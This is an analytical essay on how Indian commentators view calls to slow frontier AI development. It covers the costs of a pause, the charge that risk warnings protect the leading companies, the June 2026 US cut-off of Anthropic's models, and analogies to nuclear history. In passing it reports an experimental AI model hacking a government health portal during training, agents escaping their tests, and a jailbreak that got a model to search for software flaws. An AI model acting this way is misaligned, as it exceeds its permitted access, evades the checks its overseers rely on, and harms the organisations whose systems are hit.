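Amodei's proposal concerns only how fast companies improve their models. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep selling them to new customers. Venkatesan told CNA that slowing adoption was neither feasible nor desirable for India, and CNA made those words the headline of an article that opens with the calls to slow frontier development. The article doesn't include the question he was answering. He is probably right about adoption, but his remark has no bearing on whether OpenAI or Anthropic should take longer to develop its next model.

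MP-IDSA's warning about binding rules has a similar problem. A rule that put the same burden on everyone who deploys AI could well hurt developing countries, but a rule on training the largest models would fall mostly on the United States and China, which have 75 and 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity by the feature's own figures.

Some Indian commentators do distinguish between pausing frontier models and slowing AI adoption. Kumari points out that a pause on frontier models in the United States is not by itself a reason for India to stop building applications, and suggests that India could use a slower period to close gaps at home. Jaspreet Bindra, the co-founder of an AI training and advisory firm, told CNA that India should not slow general use but should slow deployment in fields such as hiring, credit, welfare and healthcare, where errors could do people permanent harm.

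Slower development would still affect users somewhat, because new models often perform better and lower the price of older ones. How much this matters depends on who is using the AI.

### What a one-year delay would cost

Suppose no company released a model more capable than the best now on sale for one year. Companies could still sell and adapt current models, make them cheaper and train smaller ones. The table compares this pause with losing access to current models, as happened briefly in June 2026, and with slower adoption in India, which Venkatesan opposes.

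| | New frontier models come a year late | India loses foreign models for a year | India adopts current AI a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Keeps every tool it has | Loses tools that depend on foreign models | Waits a year for tools that already work |
| Software exporter | Uses the same models as its rivals | Falls behind rivals that still have access | Loses clients to faster rivals |
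| Domestic model builder | Falls behind less quickly | May win customers from foreign suppliers | Has fewer customers |

Most of what a hospital could soon gain from AI does not depend on the next frontier model. In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, Srinivasan (2026) says that much of India's near-term gain will come from older predictive models, which are cheaper than chatbots, easier to audit and less likely to invent things. A hospital could use them to forecast how much medicine it will need. Delaying the next frontier model would not worsen the usual obstacles of electricity, connectivity and trained staff. Srinivasan fears that a decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley could switch off a hospital's AI, but a delay would not do that.

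The main harm of a year-long pause in AI development would be slower medical progress. A better model might diagnose difficult cases or help find a drug, and some patients would die waiting for it. The loss would be greatest where doctors are scarce. This is the best development argument against a pause, though the Indian critics discussed here seldom make it.

Part of the loss from a pause might be avoidable. In *Do humans know when to stop?*, Nageswaran (2026), the government's chief economic adviser, cites an observation by two Financial Times columnists. An AI system that succeeds at hacking half the time is already dangerous, but one that replaces a worker must be right nearly always. One of the columnists asks whether the laboratories should concentrate on reliability, since businesses would then adopt more AI. A hospital would benefit from a pause spent that way. But reliability has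 tended to improve along with general capability, so a strict limit on capability could delay gains in reliability.

India's IT and business-process industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year. Achyuta Ghosh of HFS Research, an advisory firm, told CNA that clients already expect faster work at lower cost and increasingly want to pay for results instead of labour. Current models are enough to cause that pressure, so delaying newer ones would not remove it. Indian firms would also lose nothing to competitors, who would be waiting for the same models.

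The delay might even help the industry, because better models threaten its main advantage, a large supply of cheaper programmers. In a survey of 651 Indian IT firms that ended in January 2026, reported by The Indian Express, 55 per cent said entry-level employment had fallen and 35 per cent said it had risen. Graduates have traditionally learned the trade in those jobs, by testing and maintaining software. Another year would give firms time to find other ways of training them, though Ghosh says current efforts are small. Software exports still grew 8.2 per cent in 2025–26, to $221.4 billion, according to Reserve Bank of India figures cited in *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

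The exporter would lose a year of new business from installing better models. It could lose more if a pause frightened investors and set off a correction, because clients would then cut their IT budgets. Srinivasan reports that planned capital spending by the four largest American cloud companies is rising by about 80 per cent in 2026 while their revenue grows by about 16 per cent, and he advises India to prepare for a correction.

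The Indian Express' *India is facing a tech crisis. But it can still catch up* reports that the IndiaAI Mission gave the domestic model builder Sarvam AI 4,096 GPUs, about a fiftieth of what a frontier model needs. The government plans to expand its pool from 45,000 GPUs to 100,000. If Sarvam's allocation grew in proportion and frontier training grew fivefold in a year, a frontier model would need about 110 times as many GPUs as Sarvam had, up from 50 times. If frontier training didn't grow, the ratio would fall to about 22. Counting chips is a crude measure because newer ones are faster.

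However, a pause in AI development would make Indian builders such as Fractal wait longer for better foreign open models, which they often use as a starting point. A low worldwide limit on training scale could also block the trillion-parameter model that Sarvam plans, but a halt by only the leading companies would not.

So a one-year delay would hurt the hospital somewhat, probably help the exporter a little, and let the model builder catch up. But under an indefinite halt, the loss of medical progress would keep growing.

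### Countries that build no frontier AI can still suffer from it

The main reply to "let others deal with it" is that harm crosses borders, as Waslekar and Ajay Kumar argue. Prashant Mali writes in The Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* that India may not build frontier models yet, "but India can certainly become the victim of one". Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, accepts much the same premise. According to Kumari, he calls AI a weapon system that rogue actors could use, and concludes that India should build faster and develop its own defences.

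CNA reports that an experimental OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health data portal during the company's internal training. OpenAI had not released the model, so slower or more careful adoption in Australia would have made no difference. The same thing could happen to an Indian health portal whatever India decided about its own use of AI. MK concludes that countries outside the laboratories deserve a say before they absorb the disruption.

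Patralekha Chatterjee also answers the diffusion argument on its own terms. She thinks safety is part of the infrastructure for using AI on a large scale, and that neglecting it can hinder adoption. Her example is Singapore, whose 2026 framework recommends limits on what AI agents can do and which tools they can access. When one part of its government introduced AI coding assistants, it first limited them to its own employees and to low-risk systems, with no access to outside tools. India could do the same without slowing anything the diffusion advocates care about.

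Such precautions protect a country from the AI it has chosen to use. Mali also wants mandatory evaluation of frontier models, which would have to cover models still in training to prevent an incident like the Australian one. Indian law cannot require this of a laboratory in California, so India would need the company or the American government to cooperate.

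## The argument that risk talk protects the leaders in AI

Some Indian commentators suspect that warnings of AI catastrophe benefit the companies building frontier AI, and the governments that host them, by protecting their lead.

According to this argument, when a leading company or state warns that advanced AI is dangerous, governments respond with licences, limits on training or export controls, which burden latecomers more than the leaders.

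Compliance takes a larger share of latecomers' budgets because tests, audits and secure buildings cost much the same for everyone. Suppose a licence required $10 million a year of such spending. That would be about 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's projected training and running costs for 2026, but 4 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget, which has to support many developers. If the licence applied only to models larger than any Indian one, it would cost Indian developers nothing. So whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its details, and general complaints about "regulation" are weak evidence that it does.

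People who distrust the companies say that talk of catastrophe works as advertising, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. They also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means getting governments to write rules that suit the industry. People who distrust states fear that the United States, alone or with China, could use safety rules to freeze the present gap in capability. Someone who distrusts the companies may want much tougher regulation of them, while someone who distrusts Washington wants Indian chips and models.

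Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?*, a September 2026 explainer, gives the clearest Indian account of how risk talk could protect the leaders in AI. It finds merit in the claim that rules sought by AI companies could raise barriers for younger startups. Countries behind the United States and China, such as India, might then have to rely on foreign platforms. But it adds that an American slowdown may not affect India immediately unless the slowdown also restricts access to AI.

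### Suspicion of the companies

The harshest Indian version of the charge that risk talk is advertising is The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026), a column by an assistant professor of AI and policy at IIT Bombay. The columnist argues that companies need the public to believe AI is immensely powerful, whether it creates wealth or ends the world, because investors have put a trillion dollars into data centres and language models in six years, while revenue is still in the hundreds of billions and goes mostly to chipmakers. Words such as "agents" and "messages" encourage this belief by making software sound like a person. As a result, the columnist says, developing nations are "conned into technological lock-ins" and spend tax money on data centres without building up academic research.

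The columnist thinks that fear persuades governments to defer to the industry's experts and let it regulate itself, whereas regulatory capture requires rules heavy enough to keep rivals out. A company might want both at different times, but evidence that it wants one is not evidence that it wants the other. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to regulate itself.

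The columnist claims that language models are "statistical pattern generators" without sophisticated reasoning or any agency. Even if that were right, it would not show that they are safe. The same column describes the attack on Hugging Face, a breach the company had to contain however one describes the software. The columnist also repeats a 2023 argument that the technology is good only at well-defined, repetitive tasks that people can check, which is hard to reconcile with that attack. The case for regulating AI in medicine, policing and the courts, where errors can ruin lives, is much stronger and doesn't depend on the dispute about extinction.

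Other writers distrust the companies' motives but don't dismiss the danger. *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), a Business Standard editorial, calls the appeal for self-restraint "little more than performative virtue signalling". To show how much money is at stake, it notes that major AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds during the year, Anthropic was planning a stock market listing at a valuation of $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for $1 trillion. But it also welcomes the discussion of civilisational risks and says a voluntary slowdown would be desirable.

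The charge also appears outside India. Serazio (2026) makes it in the American magazine Fortune, in an article titled *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

The columnist Manu Joseph offers a different explanation in *AI won't render us obsolete*. He suggests that Western billionaires fear the end of the world because they have no predators and so invent some, and that their influence spreads the fear. On this account the warnings are sincere but neurotic. Joseph also distrusts any idea that spreads very fast, because he thinks true ideas spread slowly. This is a poor test, since news of a real epidemic also spreads quickly.

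### The loss of access in June 2026

Suspicion of states gained a concrete example on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went mostly to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company that afternoon to stop any foreign national from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

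The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to look for flaws in software. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

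National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Washington did not announce the measure as temporary, though it lasted only until 30 June. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide from 1 July.

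India had more to lose from the restrictions than most countries. It is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude models after the United States, with 5.8 per cent of use on Claude.ai, and some Indian companies and agencies had just received Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*, Neehar Pathare, the head of the security company 63SATS Cybertech, complained of a "dangerous asymmetry of defence". When the restrictions eased, only a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 at first, which probably explains why an Indian official was still talking about negotiations for access on 3 July.

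### How Indians used the episode

For advocates of sovereign AI (AI that a country can build and run without permission from abroad), the cut-off was the example they had lacked. The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) collected the reactions of several founders and investors, who agreed about the vulnerability but not about the remedy:

- Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, declared globalisation dead. He wanted Indian organisations to adopt smaller open models, Chinese ones included, and did not want the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on a frontier model because "the money has far better uses".
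- Mohandas Pai, an investor and former Infosys executive, asked for 500 billion rupees a year for AI and other advanced technology, about 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget.
- Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam said that countries must be able to use and improve AI within their own perimeters.
- Aakrit Vaish, who runs an AI venture platform, said he had long argued for sovereign AI by asking what would happen if Washington turned off the switch.

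Vaish also called sovereign AI "the largest business opportunity of our times". Vembu, Kumar and Vaish all have companies or investments that could gain if Indians stop relying on American models. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's share listing should discount what these three say for the same reason.

The IIT Bombay columnist's suspicion of the industry also leads to a different conclusion from Pai's. If talk of apocalypse is a trick to sell computing power, a huge public fund for chips and data centres would give the industry what it wanted. Rakshit Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, reported that the Indian government had begun work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. So the cut-off may have done more to encourage public spending than any warning about extinction.

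Samir Saran, president of the think tank ORF, also took up the theme, saying that leverage belongs to "whoever holds the switch" and advising India to focus on capability instead of access. In Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*, the director of ORF's technology centre placed the episode in a longer history of technology denial but was more measured about the remedy, calling an end to dependence on frontier models unrealistic for the foreseeable future.

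A former Indian ambassador to China, now at the Vivekananda International Foundation, drew the broadest conclusion. In The Indian Express' *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*, the ambassador warns that the United States and China, which have most of the world's frontier computing power, may shape the rules on frontier risk, and that these rules could become discriminatory controls on other countries, as happened in the nuclear order. Chinese media make a similar charge against the United States, but present China as a victim rather than one of the leaders. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script" for widening the gap with China and then negotiating a slowdown from a position of strength.

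### What the cut-off proves

The June episode is strong evidence that Washington can withdraw a model from Indian users overnight without consulting them, but much weaker evidence that American officials invented the danger to hold others back. The officials were worried about hacking, not extinction, and they lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The order was also a poor way to preserve America's lead. Critics quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) said the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up.

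The episode also does not look like regulatory capture by Anthropic, which objected publicly and lost business. But the company's own warnings may have contributed to the controls that hurt it. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, and officials who believed Mythos was that capable had reason to worry about any way around Fable's safeguards.

The terms that ended the episode support the critics better. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners the administration had approved. In both cases an American company and American officials settled who would get a model and when, and nothing in the reports suggests that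 foreign customers had a say. A leading company that helps write its industry's standards is in a good position to make them suit it. OpenAI, however, said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

President Trump's position further complicates the theory. He calls fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and rejects a slowdown, yet his administration imposed the controls, so a state can evidently deny technology to others without warning of extinction. By the former ambassador's own account, neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to slow frontier AI development in September 2026, so a joint agreement to shut other countries out did not seem close.

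### Which proposals would burden Indian developers

Amodei's plan has three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually some international agreement that includes China. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, the plan also includes strict limits on exports of AI chips. The table compares these measures with others in the Indian debate.

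| Measure | Whom it would bind now | Effect on Indian developers at their present scale |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in leading laboratories | Anthropic and OpenAI, which have promised to admit them | None |
| Slower progress at the frontier | The leading companies | More time to catch up, but a longer wait for better open models |
| Waslekar's cap on training compute | Companies close to the cap | None for several years |
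| Limits on chip exports | Buyers outside the group Washington trusts | Severe if India is outside the group, slight if it is inside |
| Action against distillation (training a model on another model's output) | Anyone who builds on other people's models | Potentially heavy |
| A licence for every developer | Everyone | Heavier than for the leaders |
| Power to block the release of a model | The company that releases it | Loss of access, along with other users |

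Evaluators and a slowdown at the frontier are the measures aimed most directly at loss of control, and they would fall almost entirely on the leaders. The measures that could hurt Indians mostly concern trade and intellectual property. India's public pool of computing power consists of Nvidia chips, so an export limit could do far more damage than a safety test. Indian builders such as Fractal often start from someone else's open model, so a broad rule against distillation could affect them too, although Washington's campaign against it is aimed at China.

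A threshold based on training scale could also apply to Indian developers sooner than today's Indian models suggest. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, estimates that training a trillion-parameter model from scratch would take about $250 million of computing, including failed runs, and $500–600 million in all. If a chip as fast as Nvidia's H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at half its top speed, $250 million buys about 2 × 10^26 operations. The final training run would use only part of that, and newer designs would need less computing. So a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would not cover Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model, but one of 10^25 probably would. Indian negotiators who worry about capture should care a great deal about the level of the threshold and how often governments revise it.

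For now, money is a much bigger obstacle than regulation. The computing for Mohapatra's model would use up a year of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Paras Chopra, the founder of the Indian research laboratory Lossfunk, calls building a model like Fable "a compute and funding game".

### Whether the leaders mean what they say

A company's motive for giving a warning does not show whether the warning is true. A firm that sells water filters gains from reports of lead in the pipes, but only a test of the water would show whether it is there. Samrat X and Sharma apply this reasoning to AI in arguing for a camp that believes both that the industry's leaders may be fooling everyone and that AI may still kill us.

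Some people who warn about AI risk have little to gain from protecting the leaders. Jacob Coxon trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and when he resigned he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". That does not look like promotion, though Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, allows that the resignation might have been part of an orchestrated campaign, but offers no evidence and calls the question irrelevant because safety concerns have gone mainstream either way. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that he wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development, which would wreck the leading companies' business plans. Mint also notes that AI researchers in China, who have no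 reason to defend an American lead, have raised similar concerns.

The laboratories have also made some sacrifices. After its security incidents, OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Altman suggested that the company might postpone its stock market listing because of safety concerns. This is evidence that the warnings are more than advertising, because a company that only wanted to look powerful would not need to delay its own products. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, since a company might reasonably accept a short pause to get favourable rules. OpenAI had also just suffered an embarrassing failure and may have had little choice.

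Disagreement within the industry is harder to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes an industry-wide slowdown. If Meta trails Anthropic and OpenAI, a slowdown that preserved their lead would hurt it, so his opposition fits the capture theory. But Musk's company trails them too, and he endorsed Amodei's call. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supports deliberate pacing but warns, much as many Indian critics do, that a handful of companies must not control the oversight.

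The best evidence of self-interest is the leaders' choice of remedies. Admitting evaluators places some burden on Anthropic, which promised to do so without waiting for its rivals, but strict limits on chip exports burden it little and could badly hurt its Chinese competitors. Amodei may sincerely believe that a wide lead gives American companies room to slow down, but a purely selfish executive would ask for the same limits. Alberto thinks that a slowdown need not threaten Western dominance because China is too far behind. Business Standard argues in an editorial that Chinese developers are close behind. If so, slowing down would be a real sacrifice.

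The leading companies probably believe much of what they say about the danger and also favour remedies that suit them. Indians who agree can accept the warning and still bargain hard over the rules. Nitin Desai comes close to this position in Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026). His first priority is a negotiated global consensus to keep AI systems under control, and he also wants policies that prevent India from becoming "a loser dependent on others". Under such a consensus, chip exports and the threshold for training compute would matter more to India than whether Amodei is sincere.

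## The lessons Indian writers draw from nuclear history

Indian columnists who write about AI often cite the country's nuclear record, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Some conclude that when leading powers agree to reduce a shared danger, they also write rules that hold back everyone else. Others conclude that India did much of the damage to itself through moral posturing when it could have been acquiring technology. In September 2026, the foreign policy scholar C. Raja Mohan warned in *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India* about rules that two powers might make for other countries. Less than three years earlier, he had blamed India's own posturing.

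### The record they argue about

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who founded India's atomic programme, chaired a UN conference in Geneva, the first on civilian uses of nuclear technology. Mohan recalls in *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955*, an Indian Express column from the week of the New Delhi summit, that Bhabha argued for giving developing countries advanced technology when few took the idea seriously.

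India itself was getting a good deal of foreign nuclear technology at the time. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, describes foreign help as essential to the first two Indian research reactors, to the type of power reactor India still mainly uses, and to the plant at Trombay that later recovered plutonium for weapons. Canada supplied one of the research reactors, CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. Bhabha may not have intended to keep to this. According to an article in The Wire, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru said in January 1958 that India could make an atom bomb within three or four years but never would, while Bhabha was telling his friend Patrick Blackett, a British physicist, that he hoped to develop nuclear weapons.

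The NPT's cut-off date for recognised nuclear powers, 1 January 1967, let in China, whose first test was in 1964, and shut out India. Members without the bomb had to accept international inspection, while the five recognised powers promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India took part in the treaty negotiations but refused to sign. Its diplomats objected to the unequal obligations, and China, which had defeated India in a 1962 war, would keep its bomb.

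On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called the explosion peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and their club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the US Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, which India would not do. Over the next two decades, American worries about missiles and weapons design also affected Indian work on space and computing.

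| What India wanted | What the suppliers did | What India did next |
|---|---|---|
| American fuel for the Tarapur power station | The United States stopped supplying it after the 1978 law | Bought fuel from France and later from others |
| A powerful Cray supercomputer (1980s) | Washington allowed only a weaker model, for weather forecasting | Founded a state computing centre in 1988, which had built its own machine by 1991 |
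| Russian technology for cryogenic rocket engines, which burn supercooled fuel (1990s) | Russia dropped the technology transfer in 1993 under American pressure but sold finished engines | Flew its own engine successfully in 2014 |

In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons and this time called them weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests that autumn in the American journal Foreign Affairs. His essay, "Against Nuclear Apartheid", compared the nuclear order to South Africa's apartheid because it lets a few states keep their weapons and permanently denies them to the rest. Singh asked why deterrence wouldn't work for India if it worked for the West. He wanted either disarmament or equal security for everyone.

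Singh also criticised India, writing that five decades of moralising and restraint had earned the country nothing measurable except resentment at being discriminated against. So the best-known Indian complaint about unequal rules already included the self-criticism that Mohan later applied to AI.

The last episode began in July 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that their countries would resume civil nuclear trade. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from its ban on sales to countries without full inspection. India, which had protested against discriminatory nuclear rules for forty years, became the only exception to the ban. It kept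 its weapons and stayed out of the NPT. Pakistan wanted the same terms but did not get them.

### The fear of rules made by two powers

Ashok Kantha, a former ambassador to China, almost certainly wrote the 28 September 2026 column in The Indian Express warning that rules on frontier risk could become discriminatory controls. A note below the column describes its author as a former ambassador who holds a chair named after Subhas Chandra Bose at Chanakya University and a fellowship at the Vivekananda International Foundation. Chanakya University's *Shri. Ashok K. Kantha* lists the same posts for him and dates his time in Beijing to 2014–16.

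Kantha devotes one sentence to the nuclear precedent and gives no example. Mohan, writing six days earlier, says that the United States and the Soviet Union competed fiercely during the Cold War but still negotiated rules to reduce the risks between them, and that these rules inevitably affected other countries. He fears that a US–China dialogue about stability could turn into an attempt to set rules for everyone, perhaps through an "AI condominium", meaning joint rule by two powers, or through technology controls directed at others.

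The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in August 1967, while they were backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Each had its own reasons for wanting fewer nuclear states, and neither had to give anything up. Two powers can reach this kind of agreement without trusting each other or plotting against anyone, as long as both already have what they are restricting.

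Mohan finds some comfort in the present rivalry, which he thinks could limit collusion and give countries such as India leverage. The Cold War only partly supports this view, since rivalry did not prevent the NPT or the suppliers' meetings in London. Competition for business helped India more. France replaced the American fuel at Tarapur, and Russia is building six large reactors at Kudankulam.

The closest AI equivalent of French fuel is the Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Kantha reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 150,000 derivatives, and that Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil are building on Chinese models or working with Chinese partners. He still wants India to keep Chinese models out of government systems and critical infrastructure and away from sensitive data, and he would allow low-risk commercial use only with security testing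 and local hosting. This is reasonable security advice, but it means the parts of India that would suffer most from an American cut-off could not use the easiest substitute. Kantha himself says the June episode showed how quickly access can vanish.

A US–China agreement to stop releasing the most capable models openly would remove that substitute for everyone. It would also be easy to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The two governments disagree about open-source models, as Mohan notes, so such a deal doesn't look close. It would fit his and Kantha's warning much better than limits on training, which would mostly bind the countries that signed them.

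Neither writer wants India to oppose an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and both say it should welcome any step that reduces the danger. This is a significant concession, because it means an unequal rule can still be worth having. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Historians argue about how much credit the NPT deserves, and it did not stop Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons. Still, judging the treaty only by its fairness ignores whether Indians would have been safer without it.

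Kantha's remedy is for India to insist on multilateral norms for frontier AI and ask to be included in any arrangement for reporting AI incidents. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government's account of the September 2026 US-China summit repeats this, so Kantha also wants India, as a nuclear power, to adopt the principle in its own diplomacy and press every other nuclear power to affirm it.

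India could adopt the proposal easily, because its nuclear doctrine already reserves the decision to retaliate for civilian political leaders. The proposal also addresses extreme risk more directly than most of what India has signed since the Seoul summit, because a faulty or misused decision-support system is one way AI might start a nuclear war. Its weak point is verification, because no government can inspect the software in another's command centre.

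### India's own mistakes

Mohan's self-critical argument dates from December 2023, when India was about to host a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI. PWOnlyIAS's *GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), a set of study notes for civil service candidates, gives the title of his column as *Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI*. He had three mistakes in mind:

- India campaigned endlessly for the "time-bound elimination of nuclear weapons", which kept it from thinking clearly about what such weapons were for. Meanwhile it kept the option of building them open without using it, and paid heavily for that in politics, money and technology.
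- India let chances to work with the United States go. Mohan repeats a story told by a former foreign secretary, Maharaj Krishan Rasgotra, that Kennedy sent a handwritten note in the early 1960s offering to help India build a bomb before China did. He adds that the ruling Congress party nearly lost the 2005 agreement too, by hesitating after its own prime minister had negotiated it.
- India liked to look for a "third way" in technology and to proclaim itself an exception. In Mohan's view, its political posturing on technology in the 1970s set it back badly, and there is no such thing as "Indian physics".

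Although he wrote in the same column that AI threatened an even bigger catastrophe than nuclear weapons, with machines taking over from humanity, he expected demands for a ban or freeze on military AI to fail, as earlier demands had failed with nuclear weapons. He was glad that India had outgrown the idealism behind such demands. By his reasoning, Waslekar's inverse NPT would belong to a tradition that India should leave behind.

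In his gentler February 2026 column, Mohan presents the early nuclear programme as a model, because Bhabha understood that only countries with real capability can shape international rules and that India needed foreign partners to build it. Mohan argues that after Nehru and Bhabha died in the mid-1960s, India misread the geopolitics of nuclear technology, which contributed to its isolation by the mid-1970s. The programme stagnated, and India could do little for other developing countries. China and South Korea started on civilian nuclear power much later and now dominate reactor exports to the Global South.

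The comparison with South Korea leaves out what South Korea gave up. It ratified the NPT in 1975, renouncing nuclear weapons and opening all its facilities to inspectors in return for access to foreign reactors. China had tested its bomb early enough for the treaty to recognise it as a nuclear power. India had not, so the course open to it was South Korea's, which hardly anyone in Delhi would have accepted with a nuclear-armed China across the border. If India's isolation was the result of a mistake, the mistake may have been waiting until 1974 to test, when a test could only bring punishment. A test before 1967 would have made India a recognised nuclear power.

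Some historians would also dispute that Indian policy was as idealistic as Mohan makes it sound. Mukherjee and Sagar (2018), in *Pragmatism in Indian strategic thought*, find pragmatism in the nuclear weapons debate of the 1960s, when most scholars think a consensus inherited from Nehru prevailed.

Tellis gives the best evidence on how technology denial hurt India's nuclear programme. Bhabha promised in 1954 that India would have 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980. Seventy years after his promise, India had 7,425 megawatts, which supplied about 3 per cent of its electricity. Officials usually blame the sanctions that followed the 1974 test, and Tellis finds much truth in this. But he adds that the excuse is awkward for people who also say the programme was always self-reliant.

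He lists many other causes. Land is expensive, and local people often oppose the plants. Governments paid the atomic department's running costs generously but were slow to finance reactors, so the state power company had to borrow. It built reactors singly or in very small numbers, without a standard design, so its suppliers never achieved economies of scale. Engineers often found design or quality problems after construction had begun.

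The years since 2008 help separate these causes. In 2018, a decade after the exemption, a minister told parliament that capacity would reach 13,480 megawatts by 2024. In June 2024 the government moved a slightly lower target to 2029. The exemption let American companies sell reactors to India, but when Tellis wrote, disputes over financing and liability had kept plans for up to twelve of them far from completion. Denial can't explain delays that continued after it ended, and neither can the posturing Mohan describes, since India had by then chosen the partnership he recommends.

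For AI, this suggests that access to foreign models and chips matters but guarantees little. A state that secures chips and then divides them among many small projects would repeat a habit Tellis describes in reactor building.

Technology denial also led to some real achievements. Tellis recounts that after 1974 Indian engineers built largely indigenous reactors, raised their capacity from 220 megawatts to 540 and then 700, and built their own enrichment plants. Advocates of sovereign AI could cite this record, along with the supercomputer and the rocket engine. But the rocket engine took 21 years from Russia's withdrawal to a successful flight. India could wait because it had Russian engines to fly in the meantime, and because a cryogenic engine from 1993 was still useful in 2014. An AI model built in 2047 that only matched today's best would be of very little use.

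In *The Great AI Race*, Harsh Pant (2026), the vice-president for studies at ORF, compares AI with nuclear technology during the Cold War to argue that AI has moved to the centre of competition between states. He notes that AI's value lies in intangibles such as data, talent and algorithms. He pays less attention to India's own record and does not mention the NPT or the sanctions. He advises India to work with like-minded countries, avoid getting locked into a bloc and offer a middle path on governance.

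In an essay for ORF, Pant calls this India's "third way" and describes it as strategic autonomy without isolation. Mohan had used "third way" for the temptation he wanted India to resist. The two disagree less than this suggests, because both want American technology and neither wants an alliance. Pant thinks India can already act as a bridge between Western inventors and the developing countries that need their inventions. Mohan praises Bhabha for attempting much the same thing but thinks a country needs strong technology of its own to sustain it.

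### Nuclear weapons as a measure of danger

Some Indian writers use nuclear weapons only as a measure of how much people should fear AI. Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, argues that the spread of nuclear weapons since 1945 has not led to nuclear war, and that even rogue states would probably use them only if they faced annihilation. He is more worried about AI, citing the agents that escaped their tests in the summer of 2026 and doubt about whether companies will always behave ethically.

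His calm about the spread of nuclear weapons is an old Indian position. Jaswant Singh made the same claim about deterrence in 1998 to argue that an Indian bomb was no more dangerous than a French one. The evidence for this claim is that no country has used nuclear weapons in eight decades, partly because of luck.

Jagannathan had drawn a different conclusion in April, in Business Standard's *New AI tools as WMD* (2026). Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos model from the public and shared it mostly with large American companies. He compared the moment to the first atomic test and called such tools the new weapons of mass destruction. He thought the restricted release was a way to preserve America's technological edge, and said India had to build its own platforms.

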